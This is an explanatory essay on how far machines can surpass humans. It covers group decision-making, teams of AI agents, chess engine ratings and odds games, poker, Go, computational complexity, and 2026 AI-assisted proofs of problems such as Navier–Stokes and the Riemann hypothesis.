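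The twofold gap compares two existing plants, and neither is likely to be as good as a plant could be, so it doesn't estimate how much improvement is possible. It also compares firms that make similar things, so it leaves out most of the value of inventing a new product. But it does show that one organisation can produce vastly more than another without being vastly better at turning effort into results. Likewise, an AI developer that ran a million copies of a competent model would get far more work done, but that wouldn't settle whether the copies could do anything that one of them couldn't do with more time.

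### Dividing the work and choosing the best idea

How much a group adds depends on how the task combines people's efforts. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, gives rocket design as an example of a task a group can divide. One engineer knows engines, another aerodynamics and a third electronics, and together they design a better rocket than any of them could alone. Miles calls the result superhumanly broad rather than superhumanly high, because no single part of the rocket is better than a human specialist could make it.

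Dividing the work also saves time, up to a point. Ten people can add up a long list of numbers almost ten times as fast as one, but they can't simulate a storm ten times as fast if each simulated minute depends on the one before. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers split the rest evenly, they finish 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one worker. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When 5% of the job is sequential, a hundred workers are about 17 times as fast as one. Ten thousand are almost 20 times as fast, and 20 is the limit for any number of workers.

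Miles distinguishes throughput from latency, which is how long a single item takes to get through the system. A company may handle a million orders a day and still take six weeks to answer a letter. No company can react faster than the people in it, and Miles thinks this slowness is a big reason corporations can be controlled, since even governments sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. Software could have both high throughput and low latency. AISafety.info similarly notes that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute.

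Other tasks, such as having a good idea, can't be divided, but a hundred people can each suggest an idea and then choose the best. Miles ran a simulation to see how much this helps. The table shows the result for a similar simple model, in which the quality of one person's idea averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10.

| Number of people suggesting ideas | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
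| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 |

The first ten people add as much as going from a thousand people to a million. Even these figures are too high for a real group, because people with similar training tend to have similar ideas. If half the variation in quality is shared by everyone in the group, the gain shrinks by about 30%, and the best of a million ideas averages only 134.

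The model also assumes that the group can tell which idea is best. If its members picked at random, a million suggestions would be worth no more than one. Miles gives the example of the 37th move in a 2016 game of Go, which the program AlphaGo won against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators first took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be decisive. If a member of a committee of strong human players had suggested it, the others would almost certainly have rejected it. So how well the decision-makers can judge ideas limits what a group can gain from them.

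This limit matters less when checking an answer is easy. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock, however many keys people had to try first. A rocket design is harder to check. A launch is a reliable test but an extremely expensive one, and judging the blueprints beforehand takes much the same skill as drawing them.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They voted on each move, and the team played the move with the most votes. Four promising young players recommended moves to the voters, and one, Irina Krush, became especially influential through her detailed analysis. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

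The World still played very well. Kasparov wrote that he had put more effort into this four-month game than into any other, and he would have needed far less to beat a typical member of the World team. Discussion and voting brought a crowd of mostly amateurs close to the world champion's level but not above it, even though the crowd could examine far more variations than one person could.

The arithmetic of the player who wins 52% of her rounds helps to explain both results. If 1,001 voters choose between two moves and each has a 52% chance of being right, the majority has a 90% chance of being right. But if the position is deceptive and each voter has only a 48% chance, the majority's chance falls to 10%. Extra voters help only with decisions that most of them get right, and otherwise do harm. A chess game against a world champion includes some deceptive positions, and one bad move can lose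 the game. The World reduced this problem by listening to Krush, so it did best when it relied on its strongest members.

One game is weak evidence, and Kasparov had some advantages. He played white, so he moved first, and his opponents discussed their plans on a public forum. But Miles points out that in other strategy games too, a team of fairly good players who jointly control one army will lose to a single excellent player. He suspects that business strategy is similar, and that companies usually outsmart their rivals because a few of their decision-makers are unusually clever.

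### Why a company is not a superintelligence

Yudkowsky's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* sets a stricter test than winning at chess. It calls an agent efficient if its predictions are at least as accurate as those of any person or human institution, and if nobody can expect to think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it picks. Today's best chess programs come close to this in chess, because a spectator who thinks the program has blundered is nearly always wrong.

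Yudkowsky argues that corporations fail this test, and the loss of the American space shuttle *Challenger* shows how. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Some individuals involved had a better strategy than the organisation. Employees can often see that their employer is making a mistake, so a company can be much more powerful than any of its staff without making wiser decisions.

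Some ways of combining many minds work better than a committee. The price of a large company's shares reflects the opinions of thousands of traders, and few people can reliably predict it better than the market does. Traders who know more can profit by betting more, so their knowledge has more influence on the price. The vote in Kasparov's game and the decision to launch *Challenger* had no such mechanism.

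### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

If some groups are better than others at combining what their members know, the difference might show up on many kinds of task. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* finding a similar factor for groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. One factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in the groups' scores.

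This "collective intelligence" was only weakly related to how clever the members were. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, its correlation was 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the cleverest member. Its correlation was 0.26 with the members' average score on a test of how well people can tell what someone is feeling from a photograph of their eyes. Groups also did better when their members shared speaking turns more equally.

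These results seem to give only weak support to the view that mind-reading is the most valuable skill to improve, because a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation between groups and is not much higher than 0.19. Later work has also produced conflicting results. In 2014 David Engel, Woolley and others found that the eyes test predicted performance just as well in groups that communicated only by typing. Members of those groups couldn't see each other's eyes, so the test presumably measures something broader than reading faces.

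Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In their best-fitting model, the eyes test played no part in general group ability. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed published data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak. One of their concerns was that a few groups making little effort will score badly on everything, which can make unrelated tasks look related.

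In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor again, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' skills did. They had much more data than the critics, so the factor is probably real, at least in small groups of strangers doing short tasks. How much of it comes from clever members is less settled. Even on the most favourable reading, the results show that some groups cooperate better than others, not that a well-run group exceeds what the best individuals can do.

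### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can study this question more cleanly in AI models than in people, because they can change the number of minds while keeping every mind the same. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. James Evans and colleagues argued in a recent essay in *Science* that groups of AI agents should be able to solve problems that no single agent can, since groups of people do this. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) replies that this argument sounds hollow, and that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent.

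Simply adding agents often makes results worse. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared a single agent with teams organised in six different ways, using the same model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1), tools and scoring throughout. Across ten tests of reasoning, coding and tool use, five of the six teams scored between 2.56 and 11.29 percentage points below the single agent and cost more to run. The sixth matched the single agent to within the margin of error.

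GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind current models, so newer agents may cooperate better. In a separate comparison on GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI assistants, Lin found that a system which organised its work as it went got 66.72% right, more than 20 points above a team with fixed roles, which was the best system that didn't use Anthropic's Claude. Flexible organisation may have helped, but the two systems also ran on different models, which could explain the whole gap.

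An Anthropic experiment, described in *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026), shows one way that coordination fails. Anthropic gave four agents a decision to make and divided the evidence among them. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose four managers all know that a job applicant has a good degree and interviews well, but only one knows that her last employer dismissed her for fraud. If they talk mostly about what they all know, they will hire her.

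Most families of models chose correctly in only 17–36% of runs, whereas a single agent with all the evidence did so nearly every time. Human groups have the same weakness. A 2012 review by Li Lu and colleagues found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone knew everything. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was the exception among the AI models, choosing correctly about 85% of the time. Azhar and Warren don't know why it did so much better, but its score suggests that teams of AI agents don't have to fail in this way. A developer can also avoid the problem by giving one agent all the evidence, if the agent can read it all at once, whereas no chief executive could read everything that a company's staff know.

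The most impressive result from a large team came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations describing fluid motion can break down. This settled a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which is equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent.

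Mathematics suits a large team because a correct proof is easy to recognise. OpenAI published its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If each agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the key idea, one agent will almost always fail, but 10,000 working independently have an 86% chance that at least one finds it. If the idea is beyond the model, no number of agents will help. Someone would have to give the same model the same problem with far fewer agents to find out how much the size of the team contributed. The result may be due largely to the model, which OpenAI had not released.

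The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that extra AI agents are useful mainly for speed. A larger team can finish many jobs sooner, but he finds that its ability to solve harder problems grows very little with size and may stop growing altogether. Forecasts of rapid AI self-improvement often assume that many agents working in parallel will greatly speed up research. When Naam extrapolates the experimental results to a billion agents, the gain in problem-solving is orders of magnitude smaller than those forecasts assume.

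He also cites figures on OpenAI's research, where tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, using ten times as many tokens would yield about 25% more experiments. This comparison doesn't test teamwork directly, because AI experiments need computer time as well as ideas, and a shortage of chips could limit them however many agents were available. Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns to larger teams may improve.

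Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, replies in an introduction that he isn't sure how much the argument matters while models keep improving so quickly. This is a strong reply if the question is how capable AI will become, because Naam is mainly discussing copies of today's models. But it doesn't support the idea that having many agents is enough on its own. A human organisation has to recruit from the people who exist, so on work that can't be divided it rarely does better than the best of them. An AI developer can upgrade the model behind all 10,000 agents at once, which improves the best agent as well as the worst.

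## Chess: a task with a great deal of room above humans

Garry Kasparov lost a six-game match to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue two years before he beat the World team. A phone can now run a much stronger program. Chess is one of the clearest cases of machines far surpassing the best human, and we can measure the gap because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings predict results from the gap between two players' numbers. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points above her opponent's, her expected score per game is

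1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With a lead of 100 rating points, this comes to 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64, so she should score around 64 points in 100 games. A lead of 400 gives an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 about 99%. After each game, a player's rating rises if she did better than the formula predicted and falls if she did worse.

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, according to RamaChess' *What is Stockfish 18 Elo?* (2026). In May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 topped the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a project that tests chess programs against one another, with a rating of 3792. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen at his peak could expect about one draw in a hundred games against Stockfish, and no wins.

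Human and engine ratings are not on the same scale. The rating formula uses only the differences between players, so adding 1,000 points to everyone in a group would not change its predictions, and a rating means little outside the group of players who produced it. CCRL (2025) gave the same version of Stockfish a different rating, 4081, on its list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns. Engines are certainly far ahead of people, but the figure of 900 points is only a rough guess.

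### Recognition and simulation

Kaj Sotala's paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to watch for and what to do. If the fire is unfamiliar, she has to imagine how different actions would turn out. A chess grandmaster does both, seeing a few sensible moves at a glance and then playing them forward in her head to look for trouble. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps.

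A chess engine has a counterpart to each skill. Its search goes through its own possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those and so on. At the end of each line, an evaluation function (now usually a neural network) estimates which side is better off. The engine then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move, and picks the move with the best result. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side produces 810,000 lines, and looking four ahead produces more than 650 billion. Good engines therefore drop unpromising lines early.

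Superhuman play can have a simple explanation. An engine looks further ahead than a grandmaster, judges positions more accurately and makes fewer mistakes, and over 40 moves these advantages add up. Even the best humans still make serious mistakes. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) describes a world championship game from December 2026 in which both players ran short of time. The champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, was close to losing until his opponent, Javokhir Sindarov, blundered on move 32 and let him draw.

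### Starting without a rook

An engine that wins nearly every game may be just strong enough to do so, or far stronger. Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, help show which. Between two equal masters, an extra rook is normally more than enough to win.

A group of programmers outside the main Leela Chess Zero project adapted that open-source engine for odds games, and the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the adapted versions on his home computers. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) gives the results of three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. The result against Jeffery Xiong, another elite grandmaster, comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and the other results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

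| What the engine gave up | Time for each human | Opponents | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem, rated from 1900 to 2463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
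| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong | Lost 20–14 |
| Queen | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Nakamura | Drew the match |

The Jerusalem games of November 2025 were the hardest test for the engine. The humans had plenty of time and were playing for prize money, while the engine moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. It scored 22 points out of 31 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores a share s of the points is 400 × log10(s/(1 − s)) points stronger than the opposition. The engine was therefore 155 points stronger than its opponents and played like someone rated 2321, despite starting a rook down. Every human who won a game scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some players lost with scores as high as 92%.

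The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games its engine is about an even match for a 2600-rated grandmaster when it starts without a knight, a 2400-rated player when it starts without a rook, and an established adult player rated about 2000 when it starts without both knights. Skill can replace only so much material, and an engine with only a king can't win at all, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. In the queen-for-knight challenge of March 2026, several grandmasters and nine international masters failed to win a $300 prize for beating the engine over 30 games. Xiong succeeded, after losing more games than he won on his first day. The project expects the engine's results to get worse with every extra minute the humans have.

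Unlike ordinary engines, which simply play the best moves, the odds versions avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated until the human slips. Kaufman reports that they do far better at a material disadvantage than ordinary engines, at least against programs trained on human games. They benefit from the mistakes people tend to make, which looks like a primitive kind of mind-reading, but Kaufman points out that avoiding equal exchanges is sound against any opponent, because being behind by nine pieces to eight is better than being behind by five to four.

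In the odds games, a side with much less material beat strong opponents. That is a reason for caution about expecting humans to keep control of a superintelligence because they start with nearly all the money, weapons and factories. But outside chess, the losing side can often call for help or change the rules.

### When engines play each other

From the normal starting position, the best engines mostly draw with one another. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) therefore start games from openings that already favour one side. They say the draw rate in the top leagues would otherwise "soar to unacceptable levels". Even with these openings, the April 2026 final ended only 59–41, which corresponds to a lead of about 63 rating points (*TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026).

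Correspondence players have days for each move, and many of their tournaments allow engines. *Chess is a Draw*, written by a correspondence player, describes a master-level tournament in which two-thirds of the games had finished, all as draws. In the correspondence world championship at the time, every finished game had also been a draw, except those of a player who had died.

These results suggest that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, a superintelligence playing Stockfish from the normal starting position would mostly draw, as at noughts and crosses, even if it were far cleverer than Stockfish. Stockfish still has some room to improve. The Spectator describes a position that it rated as practically a certain win, although Leela had found a defence for the other side.

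Extra skill remains useful for longer against weaker opponents, because a better engine can give away more material and still win. Leela Chess Zero's developers expect much faster progress in odds games than is possible in standard chess. The remaining headroom therefore looks small when measured by results against other engines, but larger by the handicap an engine can give a grandmaster.

### Poker and small edges

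Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so skill shows quickly. Sotala cites poker as a field in which good decisions reliably improve the odds but cannot guarantee the result. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported in *Science* that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, all of whom had won more than a million dollars at the game. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, or $4.80 with a big blind of $100. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.)

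Professionals consider this a high win rate, but luck can hide it over many hands. At the same stakes, the standard deviation of a player's result in this kind of poker is roughly $1,000 per hand. After 100 hands, Pluribus's expected profit was $480, give or take $10,000, so its chance of being ahead was about 52%. That chance rises to 68% after 10,000 hands and 94% after 100,000. Brown and Sandholm could draw a conclusion from 10,000 hands only because they used a statistical method that removes much of the luck from the results.

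Someone who watched Pluribus for an evening could reasonably have concluded that it was no better than the people at the table. Its results also don't show how well poker can be played, because Pluribus did not adapt to particular opponents' habits, and a program that did might have won more.

### Is it only speed?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case because speed decides it. Thinking time clearly matters. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates, from rook-odds games at different speeds, that strong players perform about 600 points better with 90 minutes each than with three minutes. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, suggested that Nakamura, who lost 14–2 at knight odds, would be about level with the engine if he had ten minutes plus five seconds a move. But time alone doesn't close the gap. Before there were strong engines, correspondence players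 spent days on a single move, and today's programs find mistakes in their games.

Teams of one person and one computer provide a better test, because the computer makes up for the person's lack of speed. If machines were ahead only in speed, the person's judgement should still improve the team's play. Kasparov promoted this kind of chess after his defeat and argued until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the strongest computer. *AI is not normal technology* replies that the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that the human can now hardly do better than defer to the machine. This suggests that engines have overtaken people in judgement too, although people may also be unable to follow an engine's calculations well enough to know when to overrule it.

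Programs that don't look ahead provide more direct evidence. In 2024 Google DeepMind presented a neural network that chose its moves without search and reached grandmaster level in online blitz against humans. ZME Science's *New chess AI achieves top human performance* attributes its strength to the volume of training data and the complexity of the network. Speed contributed indirectly, because the network learned from positions that Stockfish had already analysed. In October 2026, Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* reported on a program that combines a small language model with the network Leela uses to assess positions. The combination was rated 2697. Without Leela's network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

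Speed is most useful in training. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours. At ten games a day, a person would need about 12,000 years to play as many. This kind of training works only because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and always determine who has won. Sotala contrasts chess with social interaction, where a program's simulation of a person is only as good as the information it already has about people. The program needs outside data to find its errors, although it could check its simulation against the many conversations recorded on the internet.

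Human experts also need feedback. Sotala quotes a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which chess masters, mathematicians, accountants and weather forecasters perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers perform badly. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether she was right, but a parole officer never learns what would have happened if he had released the prisoners he kept inside.

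Narayanan and Kapoor are right that chess is unusual, but speed at the board is only part of the reason. A task also resembles chess if a machine can practise it easily and reliably learn how well each attempt went. Much programming meets this condition because a computer can test the code, even though programmers don't have to finish within minutes. A machine can't practise marriage counselling this way, because the results take years and even then people disagree about whether the advice helped.

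### What Go players learned from machines

People have also become better at Go by studying programs that beat them. In a 2023 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals also began to play more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves tended to be better than before.

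Some of the improvement may come from memorising the openings the programs play most often. Readers of the blogger Henrik Karlsson disagree about how players learn from the software. One thinks they mainly use it to find the moves where their chances of winning suddenly dropped. Another, a fairly strong amateur, replies that this describes casual players and that top players study the analysis more closely. Either way, professionals who had spent their careers on Go had missed improvements that humans were capable of making.

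The programs also had weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, using a method that another program had discovered. KataGo was better than any human in ordinary play, but in some positions it was not close to perfect.

Before 2016, a Go professional could have mistakenly taken decades of steady results as a sign that people were near the limit of the game. *AI is not normal technology* argues that steady results may be just as misleading elsewhere, because we cannot tell from our own level of understanding how much of the world is truly unpredictable. But some steady records do reflect a real limit, such as people's record at predicting coin tosses.

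## Mathematics: what happened to problems thought too hard

Computer scientists can sometimes show why a much more powerful thinker would gain little on a task. They study computational complexity, which is how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. If each extra item doubles the work, the growth is exponential, and even an enormous increase in computing power lets a computer solve only slightly bigger problems.

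Suppose a courier's van can carry 1,000 kg, and her parcels weigh more than that in total. Each parcel has a weight and a fee, and she wants the load that earns the most. Every parcel is either in the van or out of it, so there are four possible loads with two parcels, eight with three, and 2^n with n. The table shows how long it would take to check every load on a computer that checks a billion a second, and on one a thousand times faster.

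| Parcels | Possible loads | Ordinary computer | Computer 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 thousand trillion | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 million trillion | 37 years | 13 days |
| 70 | 1.2 billion trillion | 37,000 years | 37 years |

The ordinary computer can handle 50 parcels in 13 days, and the faster one can handle 60. A thousandfold increase in power adds only ten parcels because 2^10 is 1,024, and a millionfold increase adds only 20. If the work grew with the square of the number of parcels instead, a thousandfold increase would let the courier handle about 32 times as many.

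Ramez Naam, the futurist who doubts that bigger teams of AI agents can solve much harder problems, made a version of this argument years earlier in reply to predictions that an AI would quickly redesign itself into a superintelligence. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a better mind grows faster than the designer's intelligence, each redesign brings a smaller gain than the last. Others apply the argument to scheduling, planning and anticipating rivals, where the options multiply in the same way.

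### Ways around exponential growth

The argument applies to a machine that checks every option, but the courier doesn't have to check them all. If the weights are in whole kilograms, she can go through the parcels one at a time and keep a list of the most she could earn at each total weight from 0 to 1,000 kg. Each new parcel takes about a thousand comparisons, so 60 parcels take about 60,000. The ordinary computer can do that in a fraction of a second, rather than the 37 years it would need to check every option.

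Complexity theorists still call the courier's problem hard because they usually classify problems by their worst cases. If the weights had to be exact to 20 digits, her list would become impossibly long. Real couriers don't weigh parcels that precisely, so we can infer little from the worst case about the cases they meet.

The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is another standard example of a hard problem. Twenty cities already allow about 60 million billion routes. Yet in 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip design, for which the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. The computer scientist Keld Helsgaun has found a route through 1.9 million towns and cities around the world that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. A superintelligence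 could hardly improve on that route, but only because existing programs are so good.

These shortcuts don't work on some problems. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in almost every case, so that a code protects every message and not just a few. But an attacker who can't break a code may still be able to steal the key.

Limits on perfect solutions also apply to people. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that when chess is extended to boards of any size, the computation needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. Chess engines still play far better than any human, because they only have to play better than their opponents. So complexity results can rule out perfection, but they don't measure how far people are from the best achievable performance.

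For some tasks, theorists know how much room for improvement is left. The cheapest set of cables that joins a group of towns is called a minimum spanning tree, and any method of finding it has to look at every possible link at least once. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published a method whose running time is proportional to the number of possible links, multiplied by a factor that grows so slowly it would stay below about five for any network anyone could build. Even if a superintelligence found a faster method, it would make almost no practical difference.

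A problem can also be hard for people without being hard in the formal sense. Complexity theory classifies problems that come in many sizes, such as loading a van with n parcels. Whether a particular mathematical conjecture is true is a single question with a fixed answer, so this classification doesn't apply to it. Many brilliant people had failed to answer such questions, which was evidence that the questions were hard for humans, and many mathematicians expected them to be hard for machines too.

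### From arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2023 language models were unreliable even at arithmetic. Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight recalls that the models of 2024 felt like toys when used for "real" mathematics and became useful only in the autumn of 2025.

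In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The Lean project's timeline also lists a gold-medal performance by Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic that wrote its proofs in the Lean language. The systems found the proofs themselves, but people had set the problems and knew that a gifted teenager could solve them in a few hours.

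Research problems come with no such guarantee. A language model first resolved a somewhat famous research problem in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances between points (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a polynomial formula has a polynomial inverse. Another mathematician had suggested the problem, and the model worked on it during the football World Cup final, according to *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* in Smithsonian magazine.

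The Navier–Stokes proof in September involved far more computing. The problem was one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a smooth flow to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's researchers gave the official versions of the question to separate groups of agents, asking some to prove that this can happen and others to prove that it can't. They also gave agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one, a similar question about fluids without viscosity.

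That success persuaded the researchers to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They gave the agents the new solution and passed useful ideas between groups, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). The agents then found a proof in which a vortex narrows and speeds up without limit, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on the Lean version.

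The agents also built on earlier human ideas. Their proof applies a carefully chosen outside force to the fluid, an approach pioneered by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The official question allows such a force, but as Scientific American points out, many experts had in mind a version without one. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had spent almost a year working on related problems with AI's help. OpenAI started its project after hearing rumours of their success, though it denies having seen their work.

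In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams puts the total at 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, puts it at 377 and says most came from a single prompt. That month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and that human experts had worked through the argument.

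The full Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says that the zeta function equals zero only at certain well-understood points and at points on a single line. The hypothesis implies a limit on how far a standard estimate of the number of primes can be from the true count. For the primes below a 100-digit number, roughly the first 50 digits of the estimate are correct.

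In August, Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a new result about the zeta function while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it.

Alpöge did much more than write a prompt. Torres describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper, because written versions ran to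 more than 250,000 pages.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers confirmed within a day that the proof is correct. They first checked that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer will also accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Dozens of people then compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement. Several separately written checkers also accepted every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026).

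### What explains the jump

No system found these proofs by trying every possibility. If each line of the shortened Riemann proof were a choice between just two options, the number of possible proofs would have almost 23,000 digits. Mathematicians don't need exhaustive search either, because they have a sense of which ideas are worth trying. AI models must have acquired something similar, and they improved very quickly after that.

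A large part of the reason is that mathematical answers can be checked. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts thousands of problems and training strengthens the methods that lead to correct answers. As The Straits Times explains, this is much harder in creative writing or philosophy, where people disagree about what counts as correct. In mathematics a computer can mark the work, so training can continue for as long as the developer will pay for computing time.

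Checking also allows a system with a modest error rate to complete long arguments. A system that gets 1% of its steps wrong will almost never complete 1,000 in a row without a checker. But if a checker rejects each faulty step and the system tries again until it succeeds, it needs only about 1,010 attempts to complete all 1,000. That figure is too low for real proofs, because Lean checks whether a step is valid but not whether it leads anywhere useful.

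AI systems are also persistent. While solving the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Simon Willison estimates that all the tokens OpenAI used on its set of problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Few mathematicians would spend years on an approach that will probably fail, but a company can have thousands of agents try such approaches without risking anyone's career.

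Another advantage is that one model can use knowledge from many distant fields. In a March 2026 interview, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anyone has mastered all of that, and a committee of specialists might never notice that one member's method solves another's problem.

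Narayanan and Kapoor might attribute these results to speed, as they do in chess. The agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem did about a century of continuous work in 88 hours. But mathematicians had together spent far more working time than that on the problem, so the agents must have used their time better. The comparison is imperfect because the agents could read what those mathematicians had written.

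*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) draws a much broader conclusion. Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, thought early in 2026 that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because of progress in "verifiable domains", where a computer can check the answers. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. This is a lower bar than Bostrom's definition, which requires AI to greatly exceed the experts.

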